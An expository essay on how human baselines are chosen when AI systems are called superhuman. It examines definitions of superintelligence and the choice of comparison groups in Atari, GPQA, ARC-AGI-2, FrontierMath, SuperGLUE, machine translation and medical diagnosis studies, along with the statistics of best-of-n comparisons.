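# Human baselines and human cognitive limits: how to judge a claim that a machine is superhuman

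## What a claim of superhuman ability says

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), a machine is superhuman at a task when it does the task better than people do. Researchers judge this by comparing the machine's performance with a human baseline, which represents the performance of a group of people called the reference population. Chess is the clearest case, since the best programs beat every human player. Writers now also apply the word to systems that read scientific papers, prove theorems and write software. Some speak of superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all cognitive domains. "Superhuman" has no fixed meaning until somebody states the task and the baseline, and people who disagree about whether machines have overtaken humans are often using different reference populations.

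Two articles from early 2026 disagree in this way. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economics blogger Noah Smith argued that AI already does mental work beyond any person's ability. He wrote that it can go through an entire scientific literature in a few minutes and extract many of the basic conclusions ("No human can do that"), and that it can be expert in every complex subject at once, while a person manages one or two. Smith granted that AI is "jagged", meaning that people still do some things better, but he did not think this mattered much, because chimpanzees beat humans at certain memory tasks and nobody concludes that humans lack intelligence.

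Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), a linguist and a biologist, took the opposite view in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, published in The Conversation. They argued that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. No scientist works alone, language took thousands of years of shared use to develop, and groups can outperform their most capable members. A machine that beats one person at an essay or an exam has therefore surpassed only a small part of what they mean by human intelligence.

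Much of what Smith says is compatible with what Rodriguez Louro and Rodger say, because Smith's baseline is any single person and theirs is humanity working together. A machine could read a literature faster than any researcher and still fall short of the community that wrote it. Their points about embodiment and shared moral reasoning concern how people think rather than which baseline to use, and a machine might match the results another way. They also call the comparison "a category error". If they are right, we can't conclude either that machines fall short of people or that machines have surpassed them.

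### The parts of a claim

A checkable claim has five parts: the task, the people, the conditions, the measure and the margin. Smith's example of reading a literature shows how much can depend on each.

The task is to extract "many of the basic conclusions" from a body of papers, which is easier than judging whether those conclusions are sound. The people are all individual humans, including specialists. The conditions are the time, tools and instructions each side gets. Smith gives the machine a few minutes but doesn't say how long the person gets. A specialist would obviously lose if given the same few minutes, but might not if given a year. The measure is what the comparison counts, in this case speed and breadth. Smith himself puts current systems at roughly human level on language ability and conceptual analysis. The margin is the size of the difference and how certain it is. Smith writes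 that the superhuman abilities go "far, far beyond" the smartest human, but he gives no number.

Claims about "human-level" machines have the same gaps. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the phrase cannot define anything, because people differ widely in ability, education and access to tools, and because nobody has settled on a distribution of tasks, a way of combining abilities or a fixed budget of resources. It concludes that "human-level intelligence" is only a sociological comparison. That seems correct for the phrase on its own, but the argument does not count against a comparison with named people on a named task, because whoever makes that claim can specify the missing items.

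The people are usually the hardest item to fill in. Six kinds of baseline are in use:

- An average baseline is the typical result of a broad sample of people, most of whom have no special practice at the task.
- A trained baseline comes from people who have learned or practised the task but do not do it for a living.
- An expert baseline comes from people whose profession includes the task or something close to it.
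- A best recorded baseline is the highest performance that any human is known to have reached.
- A group baseline is what several people achieve together, whether they are a small team or the whole of humanity.
- An idealised baseline is the performance of an idealised reasoner, an imagined human or agent free of limits on memory, time or attention, or of reasoning errors.

A single machine result can lie above some of these baselines and below others, so changing the baseline can reverse the verdict on the same machine. The group baseline can be extremely demanding. For example, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had described superintelligence as a system more intelligent than all humans put together.

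Nobody can recruit people for the idealised baseline, because such people do not exist, but it still enters real arguments. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, report a dispute with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk over whether human intelligence is general. Hassabis and Musk held that the brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that with finite time, memory and attention people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis and Musk were describing an idealised human, while the reply was about real people.

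A norm-referenced score, such as a percentile, ranks a performer against others. A criterion-referenced score, such as the share of a set of problems solved, measures what the performer can do, regardless of how others do. Only the norm-referenced score depends on the comparison group. An essay at the 90th percentile of all adults might be at the 40th percentile of journalists, but its number of factual errors would be the same. "Superhuman" is always a norm-referenced judgment, so a criterion-referenced score can support it only once humans have been scored on the same criterion.

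### Four definitions and their baselines

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This requires a large margin across a very wide range of tasks, but "humans" could mean typical people or the best ones. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, whose 1965 standard was more definite. He imagined a machine that could far surpass the intellectual activities "of any man however clever", so his comparison is with the best individual. Bostrom places a machine that matches the combined intellect of humanity further up his scale, and "strong superintelligence" far above that. His basic definition is therefore most naturally read as a comparison with individuals.

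Smith's case looks weaker by this standard than by his own. He describes a system with enormous advantages in speed and memory, roughly human-level conceptual ability and some remaining weaknesses, and he thinks AI may never get much better than people at judgement or taste. Such a system may be very powerful, but it does not greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind propose a more explicit scheme in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. It grades systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. The grades are norm-referenced. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" (originally "Virtuoso") systems reach at least the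 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans. The scheme also separates systems that reach a level on one narrow task from those that reach it on most cognitive tasks. A general system at the top level is a superintelligence, while AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, counts as superhuman in the narrow sense.

The three percentile levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, for example, only people fluent and literate in English count. This rule is sensible but hard to follow. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but most people cannot draw well. Under the scheme's own rule, DALL-E 2 should be compared with people who can, and the 90th percentile of that group is a much higher bar.

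In a later paper from the same laboratory, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a different population: a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, tested with the same instructions, response format and tools as the machine. The 90th percentile of this sample will often be far from the 90th percentile of skilled adults, because the sample includes people who have never practised the task. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile as their highest example and caution that even a good sample is unlikely to capture the full scope of human ability. They note that requiring a system to match the sample's maximum would be a stronger test, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A claim that a system "outperforms 100% of humans" is even harder to establish, since nobody can test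 all humans.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, want to stop using human performance as the benchmark. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. They argue that he is good at chess compared with other people but not good at all compared with an ordinary modern chess program, which takes little effort to write. In their view, a human record this low makes a poor target. They propose instead "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns something new.

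The definition only partly breaks with human baselines. It still includes "exceed humans", so anyone applying it to chess must choose whether to compare the machine with Carlsen or a casual player. (The argument about Carlsen suggests using at least the best recorded human performance.) Measuring learning speed also requires a standard for what counts as having learned the task, and Goldfeder and colleagues do not set one. They do show that on some tasks the best human performance is far from the best possible, so matching it is not a natural stopping point.

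The computer scientist Hector Zenil takes an extreme criterion-referenced approach. In the Nautilus interview *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he described superintelligence as a system that is "flawless at abstracting key features of data" and then predicts whatever is predictable. He agreed that this definition excludes humans, saying the system would have to be "superhuman and flawless". His baseline is an idealised reasoner whose performance is derived from mathematics instead of a sample of people.

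The test that his team built works as follows. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, give a language model short sequences of digits and ask for a formula that reproduces each one. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that generates it. On this view a model that has understood a sequence can compress it. The final score is

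φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100.

Here ρ₁ is the share of sequences for which the model finds a correct, substantive formula, ρ₂ the share for which it lists the positions of the ones in a binary sequence, and ρ₃ the share for which it copies the sequence. Each δ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with compression. Wrong answers score 0, copying alone can score at most 0.01, and listing positions alone at most 0.1.

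ChatGPT-4.5, the best language model in the published ranking of results on binary sequences, listed positions every time and scored 0.042 (ρ₂ = 1, δ₂ = 0.419), against 1 for the theoretical optimum. The models are old by now, but the ranking also has no human entry, which is a more lasting problem for a claim about humans. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues do not necessarily expect people to do well on such tests, so 0.042 could be below the average person's score or above everyone's. The scoring is also designed to give the top mark to methods from the same theory, including ones that the team uses to estimate complexity. A low score is evidence that a model is far from that optimum, but it leaves open whether the model is superhuman at the task.

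### Uneven abilities

Even if everyone agreed on which people to compare a system with and which scale to use, judging the system as a whole would still require combining its results across tasks, and current systems are far above people at some tasks and below them at others. For example, a machine might score at the 99th percentile on one task and at the 10th on another. With equal weights, its average is 54.5, a little above the median person. With weights of 40% and 60%, its average is 45.6, which is below the median. Neither set of weights is obviously the right one.

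Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a general version of this argument. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort and weight them. So for any formula that gives a system a precise overall score, there is another about equally plausible formula that gives a very different score. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns. Even within one domain, it can mix real insight with mistakes that few humans would make.

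People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is the rationale for summarizing their ability in a single IQ score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that this may work tolerably well within our species, but a correlation found in humans need not hold in a machine built quite differently. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and few people would take that alone as proof of human-level general intelligence.

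Their argument does not apply to a machine that beats the relevant people at every task, because it would come out ahead under any weighting. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" is therefore a more robust standard than an average, although somebody must still decide what counts as one domain. A system can also fall short of this standard for a long time while being superhuman in many respects. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which defines AGI by the median human, expects the first such system to be superhuman on many tasks already.

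A single result therefore supports a conclusion about its own kind of task and little more. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that neither a high IQ score nor a ridiculous error settles whether a system has broad ability. Image classifiers sometimes mislabel pictures that look clear to us, but humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

Errors still matter because they make a machine's performance hard to predict. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a model that kept failing at a chess endgame problem even though it could have used its superhuman coding ability to check whether the positions were valid. A competent adult usually notices repeated failure and compensates. Since the machine does not reliably do so, a person who watches it succeed at one task will guess badly about how well it will do the next.

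Burnell and colleagues propose reporting a profile instead. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and report the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms in each. The profile shows where the system is above or below the human median without weighting one faculty against another. Each faculty's score still combines many tasks, so the same problem recurs on a smaller scale. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) deals with this kind of unevenness, in which a system can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. Users can't predict from the system's average accuracy which question it will get wrong.

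## Choosing the people to compare with

Uneven abilities make it hard to judge a machine across many tasks. On a single task, the main difficulty is choosing the people to compare it with. Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, are a well-documented example. For more than a decade, researchers have compared learning programs' scores on these games with human scores.

### One games tester or the world record

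Each game counts points differently, so researchers convert raw scores into a human-normalised score. Random play counts as 0% and a human reference score as 100%:

normalised score = (program − random) / (human − random) × 100%.

In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human reference is 30.5, so a program that earns 59.3 points scores 200%.

Most Atari papers take their human scores from one professional games tester. DeepMind published the tester's scores in 2015 alongside those of a program that had learned to play from the screen, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses them as fixed values. An earlier paper, *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), used a beginner who had never played an Atari 2600 game.

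Later papers disagree about how good the standard human player is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) treats this player as an expert. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, treats the player as the human average, and *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a person with two hours of play. A reader who sees only "human level" in a summary can't tell which of these the writer means.

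Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call the tester's score a beginner's baseline. They took the world records for 58 games from an online register and put them on the usual scale. The median record was 4,400%, so in half the games the record holder had done at least 44 times as well as the tester. Rainbow, then a leading program, had a median of about 200%, which made it superhuman in a typical game by the usual standard.

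Toromanoff and colleagues then recalculated Rainbow's published scores with the world record as 100%. Rainbow's median score fell to 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games. The record holders had played for hours while Rainbow had 30 minutes, but this accounts for little of the gap. When the researchers retrained and tested a version of Rainbow without a time limit, it still beat only three records.

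Programs have improved greatly since then. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 games of the usual set. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reported a program that averaged 10,077% on the same scale. It broke 24 world records, so the best human was still at least as good in the other 33 games. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* uses a scale that sets the world records at 100% and limits how much any one game can add. It puts a version of this program at about 77% on average and reports that no program had passed 80%.

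The figure of 10,077% partly reflects the choice of human. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, while scores in Chopper Command can reach 999,900. Measured against the tester, a perfect score is worth 118% in Pong and about 15,200% in Chopper Command. A few games in which the tester scored far below the maximum can therefore dominate the average. Using world records instead reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it, because a program can average above 100% even if it loses to the record holder in most games. Fan calculated that Agent57, a DeepMind program from 2020, averaged 126% of the world records, and he still judged the programs of the time to be far from superhuman.

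*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* repeats the common rule that scores above 100% of the human baseline "suggest superhuman ability". Several programs have outscored a single games tester in all 57 Atari games, but human records contradict the claim that these programs are better than any human at Atari.

### Experts, non-experts and selected questions

GPQA is a test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry with four answer options per question, so guessing would score 25%. Its questions are meant to be too hard to answer with a web search alone. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question.

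When GPQA appeared in late 2023, the best model scored 39%, slightly better than clever, well-equipped people working outside their own subject and far worse than specialists. Both comparisons are legitimate, so whether a headline says the model is better or worse than humans depends on which group it was compared with.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the expert baseline rises from 65% to 74% after discounting mistakes that the experts themselves later identified. The higher figure is a better guide to what experts know. But unless a model gets the same allowance, its score includes all its mistakes and should be compared with the 65% figure, which better reflects how experts perform in a test.

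Most recent model scores come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that the subset consists of questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly. Because these human answers helped decide which questions are in the test, they can't also serve as a fair human score on it.

An extreme case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that two "experts" and three "non-experts" all guess at random on a large number of four-option questions, and that we keep only the questions that both experts got right and at least two of the non-experts got wrong. On those questions, the experts score 100% and the non-experts about 17%, which is below chance. On a new set of questions, all five would score about 25%.

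The real experts were not guessing, so much of the measured gap between the groups is genuine. But new experts will do worse on Diamond than the experts whose correct answers were used to select its questions. OpenAI tested this for its 2024 report *Learning to Reason with LLMs* by recruiting people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and they scored about 70%. That is the right number to compare with a Diamond score, although writers often use the 65% from the wider set.

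Current models are ahead of the typical specialist on this kind of question, and it no longer matters whether the expert average is taken as 65%, 70% or 74%. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in December 2024, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 94% on Diamond in February 2026. We can't tell from the averages whether these models are also ahead of the best specialist, because some experts must have scored well above 70%.

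### What one person solves and what somebody solves

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each one shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The average test-taker solved about 60% of the puzzles, but at least two people solved each puzzle, so writers can cite either 60% or 100% as the human level. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% in February 2026, which is well above the average test-taker's score but well below 100%.

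No individual needs to have come close to 100%. Margondai and colleagues report that 62% of 13,405 recorded human attempts succeeded. Suppose that every person has a 60% chance of solving any given puzzle, and that ten people try each one. The chance that at least two of them succeed is

1 − 0.4¹⁰ − 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ ≈ 99.8%.

A population in which everybody scores about 60% would therefore be counted as solving almost every puzzle under this rule. The 100% figure is good evidence that the puzzles are within human reach, but it does not describe any one person's ability.

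We can call a baseline pooled if it counts a task as solved when at least one member of a pool solved it alone (ARC-AGI-2 requires two). In a group baseline, people work together and give one answer. They can share ideas and catch mistakes, but they have to agree. Members of a pool never have to choose between their answers, because the person marking the test does that afterwards. A pooled score can therefore be higher than the same people could achieve in practice, since they may not know which of them is right.

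A 2025 competition measured both the average and the combined performance of human teams. Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath, invited about 40 strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts to attempt 23 of the problems in eight teams. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and at least one team solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22%, more than the average team but less than the eight teams combined.

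These percentages are less informative because they come from only 23 problems. The average team solved between four and five, o4-mini solved five, and the pool solved eight. The model led the average team by less than one problem, which is better read as a draw. The comparison with the pool also gave the humans eight attempts and the model one. A fairer comparison would pool eight runs of the model, or compare one run with one team.

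Models have since scored well above both human baselines on FrontierMath, so the contest is no longer evidence of whether people or models are ahead. The difference between the two baselines still matters for newer tests, because a pooled score can only rise as more people join. Two studies with equally able people can report very different pooled baselines just because one recruited more of them.

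### The best of how many people

"The best human" depends on numbers in the same way. Suppose ten people take a test, with an average score of 80 and a standard deviation of 6 (a measure of how far individual scores typically lie from the average). The usual 95% confidence interval for the average is

80 ± 2.26 × 6/√10, or about 75.7 to 84.3.

A model that scores 88 is above the whole interval, so it is very probably better than the average person in the population that these ten represent. The interval concerns only the average, though people sometimes read such a result as "significantly better than humans". If scores follow a normal distribution with this average and spread, about 9% of people would score higher than 88.

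On average, the best of n people drawn at random scores higher than a fraction n/(n+1) of the population, whatever the shape of the distribution. The best of three is on average at the 75th percentile, and the best of ten at the 91st. The table also shows the expected top score and the chance that a model scoring 88 beats everyone in the sample, assuming people's scores are normally distributed with a true average of 80 and a true standard deviation of 6.

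| People tested | Average percentile of the best | Expected best score | Chance that 88 beats them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 80 | 91% |
| 2 | 67th | 83 | 83% |
| 3 | 75th | 85 | 75% |
| 10 | 91st | 89 | 38% |
| 100 | 99th | 95 | less than 0.01% |

If a team recruits three people, this model will probably beat them all, and the team can report that it beats the best human. If the team recruits ten people from the same population, the same model will more likely than not lose to at least one of them, and with a hundred it almost certainly will. A claim about the best human tested should therefore always include the number of people tested. A claim about the best human alive needs a search for outstanding performers, such as the one that produces world records.

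The table can't reliably predict the best of a hundred from a real sample of ten, because ten scores give only a rough idea of the spread. With an observed standard deviation of 6, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 4 to 11, which would put the expected best of a hundred anywhere from 90 to above 107. If the test is out of 100, the upper figure is impossible and the normal distribution describes the top scores poorly. The top scorer was also probably lucky as well as good, and would on average do a little worse on a second attempt.

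### Three recent choices

Three recent proposals differ widely in whom they would test. Burnell and colleagues propose the broadest group, a representative sample of adults with a secondary education. They want a wide sample to show the full range of human ability. They want educated adults because they aim to learn how systems will cope with real situations, which often require knowledge that people acquire through schooling and adult life. They illustrate their method with invented systems and invented human scores, so researchers still have to collect the baseline.

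*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) compares machines with a "well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten areas, borrowed from research on human intelligence testing, and awards points for passing tests in each. The "well-educated adult" describes the intended standard, and the score is criterion-referenced. Hendrycks and colleagues did not recruit a sample of such adults to take the whole set of tests. Burnell and colleagues cite this work among existing efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance.

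The objection seems right if the score is supposed to show how machines compare with people. A real well-educated adult might fail some of the tests, particularly those of specialised knowledge, and without a sample we don't know how many. The approach is cheap to apply, and its standard doesn't move when the sample changes. It can be used to track progress, but not to establish that a system has reached the level of an educated person.

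Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set out to test actual experts with *TasteVal*, which measures how well a person or a model designs experiments in AI research and learns from the results. A separate AI system writes the code, so programming skill matters less. They recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two people attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt on each became the baseline.

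The result is a compute multiplier, meaning how many times more computing the human baseline needed to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. In the standard set-up, it was the only model whose interval lay entirely above 1. Claude Fable 5.1 (1.72) and GPT-6 Astra (1.60) also had estimates above 1, but their intervals extended well below it.

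The "best expert attempt" baseline is in one respect a very high bar, because it combines the best attempts of eight different people and one model has to match all of them. The 24 experts made one attempt each, on a task close to their own research. The comparison also favours the humans by setting the model's average over six runs against the best human run. A model slightly below the baseline, such as Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.84, might still be better than the average expert.

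In another respect the bar is modest, because 24 attempts on eight tasks average only three per task. If the recruits for each task were drawn at random from similar researchers, the best of three would on average be at the 75th percentile of that group, below the 90th percentile where the "Expert" level of Morris and colleagues starts. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that their experts varied widely, and the more experts vary, the more an extra recruit could be expected to raise the baseline.

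Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the published interval, 1.15 to 4.37, by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the models' runs while keeping the human performances fixed. The interval therefore shows how the result might change with other tasks or other runs of Opus 5.5, and it would be wider if it also allowed for other experts. The evidence supports a claim that Opus 5.5 beat the best of about three specialists per task, but whether it would beat the best of ten is much less certain.

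### Matching the people to the question

Which of these baselines is right depends on the purpose of the comparison. An employer who wants to know whether a machine can replace workers should compare it with the usual performance of the people who would otherwise do the job, not with world champions or the general public.

Studies of professional work can miss the people a firm would otherwise hire. Margondai and colleagues describe GDPval, an OpenAI test that compares models with professionals on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals have 14 years of experience on average. In 2025, graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's on just under half the tasks. A typical new recruit has much less experience, so a model that narrowly loses to these professionals may already do better than the person a firm would have hired.

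In medicine the mismatch can go the other way. Margondai and colleagues also report a study in which an AI system reached 80% to 85.5% accuracy on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists and could not consult colleagues or search engines. A generalist would normally ask a specialist for help with such a patient. A test of whether the system could take over diagnosis in a hospital should compare it with the specialist, or with the group of doctors who would handle the case together.

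Assessing danger requires comparing the machine with at least two groups. If the concern is that it could help people do harm, the first group should be those people working without it. GPQA's non-experts are a rough stand-in. They had the web and plenty of time and still scored only 34%, so a model that scores over 90% can give them answers they couldn't have found alone. Answering questions is easier than carrying out a dangerous project, so this gap is only a reason to investigate further. But a safety test that flagged a model only when it beat the best experts would miss this risk for a long time.

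Judging other dangers requires comparison with the strongest humans. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal partly because companies' safety frameworks track whether AI can automate AI research, and because forecasts of AI progress depend on it. The people who now do this work are unusually able researchers in well-funded teams. A machine that designed experiments better than the researchers at leading companies could speed up the development of its successors, but one that only beat a typical adult would change little. Comparing machines with the best of three recruits per task is a reasonable start, though a sample of leading researchers, some of them working in teams, would be better.

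For questions about how minds work, individual people are more informative than pools or records. An average person scores 60% on ARC-AGI-2, and researchers can compare the puzzles that people fail with those that a model fails. The pooled score of 100% hides these individual failures. To test whether a program learns as people do, researchers should compare it with people whose amount of practice is known. Fan calculated that the 100 billion frames of play used to train Agent57 amount to about 53 years of continuous gaming. A record holder is a poor comparison for such a program if nobody knows how many hours they have played.

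One study can serve several of these purposes if it publishes every person's score and how it recruited them. A reader could use the ten scores in the example above to calculate the average, the best score and the share of people the model beat. With only a single "human score" of 80, the reader could compare the model only with the average.

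## Giving people and machines comparable conditions

A human score depends on whom the researchers tested and how they ran the test. Instructions, practice, time, tools and pay all affect how well people do. A machine's score also depends on its instructions and tools, and on the limits on its memory and output. Researchers may also give people and machines different questions or mark their answers by different rules.

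*H-ARC* (2024), a study of how people do on the puzzles that preceded ARC-AGI-2, warns that its average would probably have changed if the researchers had paid only for correct answers, set tighter time limits or recruited more widely. The average describes how a paid worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, typically does at the study's rate of pay.

Few studies are this careful. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation to recommend ways to design, carry out and report human baselines. They turned these recommendations into a checklist and used it to review 115 published baselines for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough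 to measure differences between people and machines reliably.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, shows what such documentation could look like. It asks developers to report:

- how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them
- what resources they could use
- how they scored, with a reason if the developer summarises human and model scores differently
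- any differences between the human test and the machine's test

A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them.

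The last item on the list matters most, because identical conditions are often impossible. For example, testers can offer people more money to concentrate, but this has no equivalent for a model. If the developer reports the differences, a reader can at least work out which side they favour.

### How language tests scored people

SuperGLUE is a collection of English comprehension tasks. When it appeared in 2019, the language models tested were nearly 20 points behind people (*SuperGLUE*, 2019). By 2023, the human entry had fallen to eighth on the public leaderboard. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examined where the human scores had come from.

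On seven of the ten tasks, people had answered only part of the test. In BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, people answered 100 questions and the machines answered 3,245. A random selection favours neither side, but it makes the human score imprecise. People scored 89%, and the 95% interval for that score is

0.89 ± 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or about 83% to 95%.

The best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. Its lead could therefore be an accident of which 100 questions the people received.

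The researchers also scored people in different ways. For most tasks they took a majority vote among several workers, but for WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they averaged individual scores. If five people are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. WiC's human score of 80% is that of a typical individual, while the 93.6% on a task called RTE is that of a panel of five. Majority voting made the test harder for machines to beat, so the faults did not all favour the same side.

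SQuAD1.1, a test in which the solver highlights the words in a passage that answer a question, probably scored people too low. The human score came from comparing one worker's answer with those of other workers. A worker who highlighted "in 1990" when the others had highlighted "1990" would fail an exact match despite knowing the answer. Workers earned $9 an hour and were advised to complete five questions in two minutes. The best systems beat this baseline by 8.3 points on exact matches.

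Disclosed pay for people doing the SuperGLUE tasks ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay reduced some human scores. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by varying the pay, and mistakes in the answer key could also explain the low scores. For one question in MultiRC, a reading task on which people did badly, the key marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as wrong.

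A faulty answer key hurts people more than machines. The leading systems had trained on examples from the same source as the key, so they could learn its quirks. In one SuperGLUE task, when a speaker says "I don't think" something is true, the key usually labels the claim false, although the speaker has only expressed doubt. A system can learn this pattern without understanding the conversation, but a careful reader will get such questions wrong.

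An earlier study by Nangia and Bowman supports this explanation. On GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, they kept only the questions on which five annotators agreed. The gap between people and systems widened by more than 3 points on average. On some tasks the systems scored lower on these questions than on the full test, which suggests that some of their success came from matching mistakes in the answer key.

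Tedeschi and colleagues asked 25 participants at a conference in Copenhagen to answer six WiC questions. Most participants disagreed with the official answer on three of them. Six questions are too few to estimate how often the official answers are wrong, but the result shows that a low human score on this task does not necessarily mean that people misunderstood the words.

The workers and the machines also had very different amounts of practice. Most of the workers saw 20 or 30 practice examples, whereas the leading systems had been trained specifically for the tasks. ChatGPT, which had no such training, scored only 58% on a task where people scored 100%.

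In other studies, the people get more preparation than the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants sometimes receive instructions, practice trials and attention checks while the model gets the question with no examples. Andrew Lampinen showed in 2024 that this difference can reverse a result. Earlier work had found that language models did worse than people on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received training. Once Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did better than the people had.

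Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that the evidence showed neither that language models were superhuman nor that people were still better. That seems right for the benchmarks they examined. Correcting one fault might raise the human score and correcting another might lower it, so we can't assume that people would have outscored the models on a fairer test.

### Who judges a translation

In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers rated the translations one sentence at a time.

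This definition makes the choice of judges especially important. Ratings from careless or inexpert judges vary more, which makes a real difference harder to detect, so a study that relies on them can find "parity" between translations of unequal quality.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare the same machine output with human translations. The translators preferred the human version for accuracy when they saw whole documents, but had no significant preference when they saw isolated sentences. They preferred it for fluency in both conditions. Some mistakes, such as translating the same name in two different ways, are visible only when sentences are read together.

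Antonio Toral and colleagues found that about half of the "Chinese" sentences in the test were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, which made it easier for the machine to translate. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. Professional translators also agreed with each other more often than non-experts did, and saw a larger gap between the human and machine versions.

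The original finding may well have been accurate for isolated sentences, with that mix of source texts and those judges. It did not support the broader claim that a machine could translate a news article as well as a professional, because readers see the whole article.

Readers of more recent papers often can't check for such problems. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) used a list of 37 questions to examine how papers from 2023 to 2025 on computer-generated text reported their human evaluations. Twenty of the questions were about core details that other researchers would need. It found that papers often left out important details, even though it gave credit for any information, however inadequate.

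### Doctors without reference books

Microsoft's 2025 comparison of an AI system with 21 physicians raises a problem about the tools the physicians were allowed, as well as about the choice of generalists. Harsha Nori and colleagues gave each solver a short description of a patient. The solver could then ask questions and order tests, which a language model answered from the full case file, before committing to a diagnosis. The physicians, working without search engines or colleagues, averaged 20% accuracy, at least 60 percentage points below the AI system.

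Microsoft presented this restriction as a way of measuring unaided human performance. Another reason for it was that the New England Journal of Medicine had published the cases, so doctors could have found the answers by searching. But the ban also kept doctors from information they would normally use. A doctor who suspected a rare disease, for example, had to remember its symptoms instead of looking them up.

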